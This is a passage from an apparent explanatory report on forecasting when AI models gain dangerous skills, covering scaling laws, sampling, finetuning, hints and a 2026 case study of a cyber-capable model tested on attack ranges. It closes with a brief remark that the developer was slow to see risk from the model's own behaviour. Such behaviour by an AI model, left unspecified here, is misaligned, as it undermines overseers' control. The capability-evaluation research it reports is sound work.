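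These percentages refer to the reducible loss. Researchers usually report errors as a share of the total loss, which makes them look smaller. For MMLU, the predicted total of 0.753 includes a floor of 0.45, so the reported error of 1.3 per cent is about 3 per cent of the reducible loss. That is equivalent to changing the compute by a factor of about 1.3. For ARC-Challenge, the floor is 0.65 out of about 0.78, so a reported error of 7 per cent is about 40 per cent of the predicted reducible loss. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a loss that the formula predicted would take more than ten times as much compute.

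A small error in a predicted score can mean a large error in the predicted compute needed to reach that score. On the fitted MMLU curve, ten times the compute adds only about 6 points to the score of the 7-billion-parameter model. An error of 4 points, the average over the eight tests, therefore corresponds to an error of about a factor of four in compute.

The loss floor is hard to estimate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of training runs, each with 128 runs at sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied widely. Small models' losses are far above the floor, so they provide little information about where it lies.

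Careless training of the small models adds to the error. The team varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. They found no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. With 64 combinations a law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. Some reported failures of extrapolation may therefore be due to badly tuned small models, and better tuning could reduce them.

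That optimism applies to the loss. To get from loss to skill, Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on models trained on the same text having the same skills at the same loss, a regularity that Du's loss thresholds also depend on. They warn that changing the training text breaks this link. Developers change their text between generations of models, so they can't simply extend an old series of smaller models to forecast a new model's skills.

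### The range over which forecasts hold

The tested forecasts differ widely in distance and in how much their developers disclosed about the error.

| Forecast | Skill | Target's compute, relative to the largest small model or last checkpoint used | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Python problems, without the 15 hardest | at least 1,000 times | no figure; "very accurate" on one group of problems |
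| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times for the loss, less for the sigmoid | no figure; slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | eight multiple-choice tests | about 80 times | 0.6 to 10.4 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | the same eight tests | about 200 times | 0.3 to 11.1 points |
| Patel and colleagues | ten multiple-choice tests, within one training run | about 18 times | 0.1 to 6.9 points |

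The two longest forecasts come from companies that chose which results to show, so the detailed evidence covers forecasts to models with up to about 200 times the compute. Bhagia and colleagues also tried their ladder on a 32-billion-parameter model, which took nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The errors were larger overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Cutting the ladder's budget reduced accuracy more. When the small models used a total of 0.1 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute instead of 3.2 per cent, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 to about 12 per cent.

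Forecasts work best when the small models already do better than chance, the test has thousands of questions, and the developer keeps the training text and method the same. Under those conditions, a developer can often predict a score to within a few points at 100 times the compute. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and OpenBookQA has 500, which probably explains some of the difference in how accurately their scores can be forecast.

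The skills in these tests are also simpler than those that worry advocates of a cap. Most of the tests require choosing among a few given answers, and the Python problems require one short program. Patel and colleagues say they have not tested their method on tasks that take a model many steps. On such tasks, small errors in the predicted success rate of each step would multiply.

If small models already show a skill, a developer can therefore often estimate a range for the scale at which it will become dangerous, and use that range to set a safety margin. The claim that nobody can predict this scale is too strong for such skills. Suppose a developer uses a ladder to predict that a harmful skill will appear at 10^27 FLOP, the scaling exponent is 0.05, and the loss at which the skill appears is uncertain by 10 per cent. The skill could then appear at about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer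 would need to begin close testing before that point. If the error were as large as the one on ARC-Challenge, testing would need to begin below 10^26 FLOP.

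## Forecasting a skill that no model yet shows

The claim that nobody can predict the scale at which models become dangerous is strongest for skills on which every existing model scores at or near zero, because a developer who tests small models of increasing size then has no trend to extrapolate. Since 2023, several teams have looked for ways to get a usable measurement from models that fail. They mostly studied skills that some larger model already had, so that they could check their predictions.

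### Why a row of zeros gives no forecast

Suppose two small models, one trained with ten times the compute of the other, each attempt 1,000 questions and get none right. Their true success rates might be 0.005 and 0.05 per cent, with the odds of success rising tenfold for each tenfold increase in compute. A model with a thousand times the compute of the larger one would then succeed about a third of the time. The true rates might instead be 0.0001 and 0.0002 per cent, with the odds only doubling for each tenfold increase in compute. The same large model would then succeed about once in 60,000 attempts. Two scores of zero are the most likely result in both cases, so a forecaster can't use them to determine which is true.

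The prediction from a sigmoid fitted to such scores depends mostly on noise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The sigmoid predicted nearly 100 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the model actually scored 12 per cent. The paper also fitted sigmoids to the scores of Delphi, an open series of models built with one recipe, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The prediction for the largest model was too high when the fit used only the three smallest models, and 13 points too low when it used every model trained with up to 10^20 FLOP.

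### Drawing many answers

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester can find that out by letting it try often enough. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same question again and again, with some randomness in its choice of words, until r of its answers have passed the test. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

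PU = r/K

If a model's true success rate on a task is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Estimating the rate to within about 10 per cent takes 100 successes, or about a million attempts.

Hu and colleagues used an r of only 1 or 2 to save computation, and stopped at about 100,000 attempts. Such a small r makes the estimate for a single question very rough. It also makes the estimate too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very large overestimate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the estimates would average about nine times that rate with r = 1 and about twice that rate with r = 2.

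The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. From the scaling law for the loss, they derived a formula for the success rate of a model with N parameters:

PU(N) = exp(−c·N^(−α))

This relationship is a straight line on a plot of ln(−ln PU) against ln N. The researchers fitted the line to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest model. For the most precise forecasts, they fitted each question separately and used the loss on the correct answer where a small model had too few successes.

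| Test | Forecast (per cent) | Actual (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987 | 5.990 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40 | 4.28 |
| Date Understanding | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Emoji Movie (name a film from emoji) | 0.311 | 0.261 |

The first result, an error of 0.05 per cent of the score, is the one given in the paper's abstract. The error on Emoji Movie is about 19 per cent, which is still small for a skill that an ordinary test would not detect. However, the forecasts covered only a small increase in compute. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest took only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

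The method had problems with eight BIG-bench tasks that require a model to follow an unusual pattern shown in the prompt. On five of them, improvement sped up as the models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would have underestimated the large model's skill. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues suggest that progress speeds up because a model may have two internal ways of solving the task, one that works better in small models but improves slowly, and another that starts out worse but improves quickly. Nearly all of a small model's successes come from the first method, so its scores contain almost no information about the second, which later takes over. They argue that the speeding up does not come from tasks having several steps. If each step's success rate follows the formula and the rates multiply, the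 hardest step increasingly holds the model back, and progress slows relative to the straight line. A curve based on two methods fitted the data better than the straight line, but the team had not used it to predict the performance of a model left out of the fit.

PassUntil also needs a test on which guessing scores zero, because a 25 per cent chance of guessing right would hide a true success rate of 0.01 per cent. The attempts can also be expensive. Van Adrichem's team estimates that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack, costs $3,000 to $5,000, so finding one success in 10,000 attempts would cost $30 million to $50 million.

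### Finetuning the small models

A forecaster can train small models on the task until they begin to manage it, instead of waiting for a rare success. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuned models start to improve at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. The improvement began earlier when the models were finetuned on more examples.

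They described a model's score by a line that stays flat until the loss L falls to a threshold η and then rises:

score = B + A·max(η − L, 0)

B is the score before the skill appears and A sets how fast it rises afterwards. The threshold depends on the number n of finetuning examples:

η(n) = k·(log n)^α + c

The team finetuned saved copies of one small model on subsets of different sizes, often only a few hundred examples, and fitted all the constants together. It then set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting η is the loss at which a model should begin to show the skill without finetuning.

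The test used OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the 3-billion-parameter copies scored at or near chance, while the larger models acquired the skill during training. Snell and colleagues predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats on each task using only the small model. They then removed the best-trained copies step by step to see how early a forecast could have succeeded.

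| Task | Compute at which the skill appeared, relative to the best-trained copy needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A fourfold lead in compute covers about one doubling of model size if the developer increases the training text in proportion. Snell and colleagues say this is far less than the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for skills its small models already had, and that high-stakes decisions may need a lead that large.

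The team also forecast when Llama 2 models would become able to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. From finetuned versions of the three public Llama 2 models, the team predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size. The forecast was that the skill would appear at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, a drop that would require more than a fourfold increase in size. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats, which the team counted as a success in its other tests, would change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three.

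Snell and colleagues acknowledge that finetuning may have less effect on tasks that combine many skills, such as those an agent carries out. They also don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change that more pretraining would have brought anyway or exposes an ability the model already has. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous skill, anyone with the weights and those examples can already have it, and the model becomes dangerous in their hands earlier than forecast for the unmodified model.

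### Giving hints and taking them away

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of changing the model. They give a model part of a worked solution, measure how its score rises with the amount of help, and extrapolate back to no help at all. They control the help in three ways:

- Truncation shows the model the opening part of the solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a share of its words blanked out.
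- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, which can see the solution, influence the choice of each token.

In its simplest form, the formula they fit is

score = σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃)

Here σ is the standard sigmoid, C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Because compute and help are added together, each can substitute for the other. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, showing the model half the solution (H = 0.5) would raise its score as much as using about 30 times (10^1.5) the training compute. Giving small models hints therefore reveals the rising part of the curve, which can't be seen in their unaided scores.

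The best result comes from Delphi on GSM8K. Every model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent without hints. The team used logit mixing and only models with up to 10^20 FLOP to forecast the score of the 10^23 FLOP model, which had a thousand times more compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9 per cent. Across nine choices of which models to include, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

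The accuracy depended on repeating the training runs. When the team used one run at each compute level instead of averaging up to three, the average error rose to 10.2 points. Zhao's experiments with random seeds suggest that the error rose because a single run at these sizes can score well above or below what is typical.

Masking and truncation are easier to use because they need no second model. On Delphi, one predicted too high a score and the other too low, so the team averaged them. The median error across this series and four families of post-trained models was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary sigmoid. The tests were GSM8K, AIME and a subset of the expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The ordinary sigmoid is a weak baseline, since it is expected to fail on scores near zero. The team's main results also leave out pairs of family and test on which even the largest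 model scored zero, so they don't measure how often the method predicts a skill that doesn't appear.

The hints came from models that could already do the task. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the team had frontier models write ten correct solutions to each problem and then remove the final answers. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because a model had to be able to solve each one. If no model has the skill, people have to write the solutions, which they can't do for an unsolved scientific problem.

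### From a base model to a coding agent

A base model may also score zero because it lacks behaviors that post-training adds. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes bugs in real software by running commands over many steps. Base models mostly can't produce a correctly formed command, so they score near zero regardless of how much they have learned about programming.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested base models on software repairs that were nearly complete. They replayed successful repairs by strong agents, running the software's tests after every change to the code to find the change that first made them pass. They then gave a base model everything before that change and measured the probability it gave to the change, whether it could pick the change out from three that failed, and whether any of up to 32 attempts of its own passed the tests.

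The team compared these measurements from ten base models with the scores of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. When the measurements used repairs from a separate benchmark, the rank correlations were 0.96 for the probability, 0.87 for the choice among four and 0.95 for the model's own attempts. Scores on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems, had a correlation of −0.39. Because the post-trained models came from laboratories with different methods, the team also finetuned three of the base models in the same way, and these ranked in the predicted order.

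This method ranks existing models. It doesn't estimate how much compute a better agent would need, and ten models are too few to show how large its errors might be. A developer could use it after pretraining to judge whether post-training is likely to produce a strong agent. That would give a warning before the skill appears, but after the developer has paid for most of the pretraining.

### Changes inside the network

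Researchers can also look for changes inside a network that come before the skill. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies the skill of continuing a pattern with induction heads. Howe chose the signal beforehand, which was the formation of the earlier attention head that induction heads rely on, and recorded its false alarms.

In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, this signal appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15 per cent of the training run. With the rule fixed in advance, Howe's predicted intervals contained the true step in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. He then built a language in which the same head was useful for another purpose, and trained 10 networks that could not develop induction in it. The signal gave a false alarm in all of them. Combining it with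 an early change in the network's behaviour removed the false alarms, but Howe could design both this test and the fix because researchers already understood how induction heads form. The forecasts also cover only timing within one training run, so a developer can't use them to predict what a larger model will learn.

### What dangerous skills lack

To use any of these methods, someone must name the skill and have a way to tell success from failure. Methods that forecast a score or a threshold also require a series of similar models or of saved copies from one training run.

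| Method | Additional material | Furthest lead in compute reported above |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | thousands of attempts per question, and a test that guessing can't pass | about 2.6 times |
| Finetuning (Snell and colleagues) | at least a few hundred solved examples | 4.3 times |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | a worked solution to every problem, and preferably several training runs per size | about 1,000 times, to within 3 points |
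| Starting near the end of a task (Yu and colleagues) | successful attempts by stronger agents | none; ranks existing models |

Researchers have named several dangerous skills and built tests for some of them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, lists WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, along with tests of cyber attacks, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and autonomous work. It notes that many of these tests each belong to a single company or cover a single capability, so their results can't be combined into one profile. WMDP is also multiple-choice, so PassUntil can't be used with it.

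Grading is easiest in computer security, where software can check whether an attack worked. In biology, the important question is how much a model helps a person carry out a dangerous project, and answering it takes a trial with human subjects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that such trials can take months, and proposes estimating how much a new model version helps from its scores on public benchmarks, using a formula fitted to older models. The proposal is untested, and a formula fitted to models that gave little help would have the same problem as a sigmoid fitted to zeros.

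Forecasters could also use a proxy, a simpler task whose scores correlate with performance on the skill they care about. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that took this approach and found emergent skills harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. A proxy for weapons design might be spotting mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Researchers can't confirm that a proxy predicts a skill until some model has that skill.

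Worked solutions are the hardest requirement to meet. A complete solution to a weapons design problem is a set of instructions for a weapon, so only a few specialists with security clearance could write or keep one. The need for similar models is easier for a frontier developer to meet, because it can train its own ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one training recipe. Outsiders have few ladders to use. Of the five model families that van Adrichem's team used for its forecasts, only Delphi was built as one.

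None of these papers reports testing any of the four methods in the table on a dangerous skill. Snell and colleagues give biological risk and malicious software as reasons for their work but test their method on ordinary benchmarks. Van Adrichem's team says it did not try hints on safety tests and recommends doing so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Jones and colleagues (2025), who forecast rare behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They estimated how often a given model would show such behaviours over far more queries than they had tested, but did not predict the skills of a larger model.

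### Skills nobody thought to test

Without a named task, a forecaster has nothing to sample, finetune on or hint at, so none of the methods above addresses this part of the argument for a cap. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that his company's models may gain skills it isn't testing for, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

A broad collection of tasks can catch some jumps that nobody predicted. BIG-bench's contributors wrote more than 200 tasks without knowing which would show a jump, and dozens did. It is harder to judge how much such a collection misses. If 200 tasks were a random sample of everything a model might do, and none revealed a dangerous skill, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of all tasks would reveal one. But 1.5 per cent of a very large number could still be many tasks, and the sample isn't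 random, because people write tests for skills they have already imagined.

AI systems could search more widely. One model might invent thousands of tasks, give them to a new model and its predecessor, and report where the new one did much better. In Arora and Goyal's example of 10,000 skills, even a million tasks would cover only about one in 400 million of the possible four-skill combinations, so the search would have to concentrate on those likely to do harm. It would also miss skills whose results the model running the search couldn't check.

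When a search finds a new skill, forecasting becomes possible again. A developer that has kept its older models can run the new test on all of them the same day and see whether the skill had been growing unnoticed. If they all score zero, it can try to draw out the skill with hints or finetuning. A search of finetuned models might even find a skill somewhat before ordinary models show it, but only if the finetuning examples happened to be relevant to it. Otherwise the search begins once the larger model exists, so its value depends on whether developers can contain that model while they look.

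## What was foreseen and what was not in the frontier models of 2025 and 2026

Between releases, companies that sell models change the training text, the post-training and the tools a model can use, as well as the amount of compute, and they publish few of the details. A jump in skill between two releases therefore doesn't measure the effect of scale alone. It can still show whether people who were tracking that skill closely predicted its next level, and how soon they noticed once it arrived.

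The main case is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave it to more than 50 organisations so that they could repair important systems first. Outsiders can only guess how much of the difference from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, comes from scale. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a self-described highly speculative blog post, supposes that the new model has at least ten trillion parameters.

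### Averages over many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. In a common form of the theory, the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

score = σ(a_j·(θ_i − d_j))

σ is again the standard sigmoid, θ_i is the model's capability, d_j is the benchmark's difficulty and a_j sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Capability and difficulty share one scale, so a model can have an index value even if it took only some of the tests.

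The index has been fairly predictable. Epoch AI estimated from data to December 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. With data to September 2026, its estimate was about 14.

Individual releases fit the line less well. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic computed its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its earlier models had followed a steady line, and Mythos Preview scored above it. Anthropic then fitted two straight segments to the trend. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three earlier models marked the bend. The range is wide because so few models lie after the bend.

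The index is also least precise for the strongest models. In the formula above, a small gain in capability raises a score of 50 per cent about 25 times as much as it raises a score of 99 per cent. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so it could learn little from them about how far above the line the model was.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looked at Epoch AI's index and concluded that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks this should surprise nobody, since Mythos Preview is larger than the earlier Opus and Sonnet models it is compared with and ought to benefit from its size as well as from being newer. Anthropic credits specific advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret. Both explanations could be true if those advances made a larger model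 worth training. A forecaster without that inside knowledge could have predicted the general level of the frontier in 2026 quite well and still been off by months on a particular model.

Another broad measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calculates from METR's results that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4 months.

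The limits of the test partly explain this apparent calm. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In that range, a model far above the trend would look much the same as one slightly above it.

### A narrower trend that broke

AISI has tracked models' skill at cyber attacks since 2023, so people had identified this danger and were measuring it. In its narrow suite of tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per model per task so that old and new models can be compared.

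If the horizon now is H₀ and it doubles every T months, then after t months it should be

H(t) = H₀·2^(t/T)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time T was 8 months, which implies growth of 2.8 times over a year. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies growth of 5.9 times. Three months of new results had therefore roughly doubled the one-year forecast. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

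AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours is a factor of 30, or about 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at a doubling time of 8 months and 23 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and few of them have human timings, but the gap between the projected and actual times is too large for that alone to explain.

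AISI had checked whether its trend depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a sensible test of how well the trend fit past models, but it could not show that the next two models would depart from it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) measured the same break in another way, by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and comparing each model with the linear trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, so a forecaster would have expected its level of skill around the end of 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. These errors are small compared with those in AISI's horizons.

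How sudden the improvement looked depended heavily on the test. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce a known flaw from a description, it looked like an ordinary upgrade. Anthropic reports that the score rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. A harder test starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser and asks for a complete working attack. On that test, the success rate rose from 1 to 72 per cent, according to *How scary is Claude Mythos* (Wiblin, 2026).

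Mythos Preview's 72 per cent success rate on Firefox describes one particular setting, and we shouldn't read it as a success rate against software in general. Anthropic ran 250 attempts, and nearly all the successful ones relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws.

Not every part of the skill jumped. Epoch AI sees a clear leap in exploiting flaws, which it distinguishes from finding them. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already checked by several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

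### Whether Anthropic trained for it

Project Glasswing attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skill to its ability to reason and to write code as an agent. Anthropic's security researchers were more direct in a statement quoted by the news site Claw Times: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They described the skill as a consequence of general improvement in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a study published in November, repeats this explanation on Anthropic's authority, so it isn't independent confirmation.

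*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* proposes instead that Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning directly on cyber attacks, a task almost ideal for that method. There is plenty of software to practise on, a program can check whether an attack worked, and Anthropic already had the necessary test environments from its safety evaluations. The post also points to the uneven results, with enormous gains on cyber tests, large ones on programming and smaller ones almost everywhere else. It argues that larger pretraining runs usually bring broad and modest gains, while a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

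The argument about the pattern is somewhat persuasive, but the post's writer claims no inside knowledge, and Anthropic's researchers know what they trained. However, their word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. A model that spends much of its post-training fixing bugs, running programs and recovering from errors practises many of the skills an attacker needs, even if no exercise involves an attack. The cyber skill would then be a by-product, as Anthropic says, but of post-training rather than sheer size.

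GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend only weeks after Mythos Preview did, and Wiblin reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of similar results with his company's own coding model. This is weaker evidence than it might seem that better programming brings better hacking, because both companies could have got these results by adding cyber exercises. To settle the matter, Anthropic would need to give one base model its usual post-training with and without particular kinds of programming task, then compare the results.

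The three explanations have very different implications for a cap. If the skill came from a larger pretraining run, a limit on scale might have delayed it. If it came from general programming practice, developers could produce it by accident at a scale they have already reached. If Anthropic trained for it on purpose, the people doing the training had reason to expect it, even if it surprised outsiders.

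### What the step count could have told

AISI's most realistic tests are its cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

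The share of runs completed rose from zero to nearly a third in one release, while the average number of steps rose by six. All-or-nothing scoring makes the change look abrupt, as it does on benchmarks. The practical question is whether someone who knew only that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps could have predicted the completed runs. That average was available because AISI had already published step counts for models up to Opus 4.6.

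A simple model gives one answer. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability p and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

p + p² + … + p³² = p·(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

and the chance of completing the whole range is p³². The value of p can be worked out from the average.

| Model | Average steps | Implied p | Implied chance of a full run | Full runs seen |
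|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 22 per cent | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 0.976 | 46 per cent | 3 of 10 |

Under this model, an average of 16 steps was a strong warning. It implies that Opus 4.6 could already finish about one run in five, and that there was only about a 9 per cent chance of it finishing none in ten. A forecaster would have expected a full run very soon, perhaps from Opus 4.6 itself with more attempts.

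But the steps are probably not equally hard. If the first 16 were easy and the 17th were beyond the model, it would still average 16 steps but would never finish, however often it tried. The same average can therefore come from a model that is close to finishing the task or from one that is stuck at a single step. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know where the individual runs stopped. If the stops are spread across the range, the model is close to finishing, but if they cluster at one step, finishing depends on when a model gets past it.

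AISI's figures for Mythos Preview suggest there may be a barrier near the middle of the range. The model completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts, 96 of them in its three full runs. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. The difference between the models came mostly from a few runs that got past the middle of the range and then finished. Ten runs are too few to establish this. If both models had the same chance of finishing, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten.

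Later tests removed most of that doubt. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. AISI notes that skill can change greatly without a new model release. A developer that tests a model and then keeps training it can't assume that the result still holds.

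*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a penetration-testing study, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with partial success coming before complete success. An agent built on Kimi, a model with freely available weights, completed between 7 and 9 of 14 subtasks on two machines before it stalled. A newer agent built on Claude completed all 14 every time. According to the paper, the two set-ups differed in every respect, so the comparison can't establish what caused the gain. It also doesn't show how long the interval between partial and complete success would have been for a single line of models.

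Partial credit is useful only if a suitable test exists, and the need for one often became clear late. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Within weeks, academic researchers had released one that divides exploit development into 16 graded stages. It showed that models since Opus 4.6 had been making progress through the intermediate stages, and that only Mythos Preview regularly reached the later ones. Had the benchmark existed in February, it would have given an early signal that the older tests did not, though it would not have predicted when a model would reach the later stages.

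The cost of testing also limits how much warning evaluations can give. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on a cyber range, and the models kept making progress up to that limit, so tests with a small budget would have missed part of what existing models could do. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a perfect forecast of when a model would finish one wouldn't tell us when it could defeat a well-protected company's defenses.

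### Forecasts with dates attached

Few people had stated in advance when a model would reach this level of cyber skill, though the general direction was known. Wiblin says there had been signs for a while, but people expected the change to take years and it came within months. This is a recollection after the event, so it cannot be scored as a forecast.

The announcement prompted some clearer predictions. According to Claw Times, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected other laboratories to release comparable systems in six to eighteen months. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* predicted that models with freely available weights would come close within a year. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would be widely available in six to twelve months.

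By the autumn of 2026 the results were mixed. GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos Preview result on The Last Ones almost immediately. Epoch AI found it close to an early internal version of Mythos Preview but well behind the version that partners received, a difference that had not been visible on nearly saturated tests. GPT-6 Astra came closer to the early end of Graham's range. OpenAI classified it as having critical cyber capability less than five months after the Mythos announcement, although that classification does not compare the models on a shared test.

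Developers of open models were further behind. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on the 16-stage benchmark. It also cites AISI's finding that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. The one-year prediction for open models could still come true.

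In one respect, progress after April's jump was slower than people might have expected. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as only modestly better at tasks such as developing exploits. On a benchmark of complete simulated attacks that wasn't close to saturated, Epoch AI lists 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cyber tests. A forecaster who assumed the spring's rate would continue would have overestimated progress, whereas those who trusted the earlier rate had underestimated it. AISI had said that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

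Cheng and colleagues measured how much money models could steal in simulations by exploiting flaws in financial programs on a blockchain. The amount doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months afterwards. An earlier Anthropic post had said that this doubling would "eventually" plateau, and it had not done so by May. But the updated test has only 12 cases and adds up dollars, so solving a single valuable case can change the total a lot. Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to solve all 12.

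### When the developers knew

Anthropic recognised Mythos Preview's cyber skill before any public release and withheld the model, at considerable cost to its revenue. It was slower to recognise the risk from the model's own behaviour.

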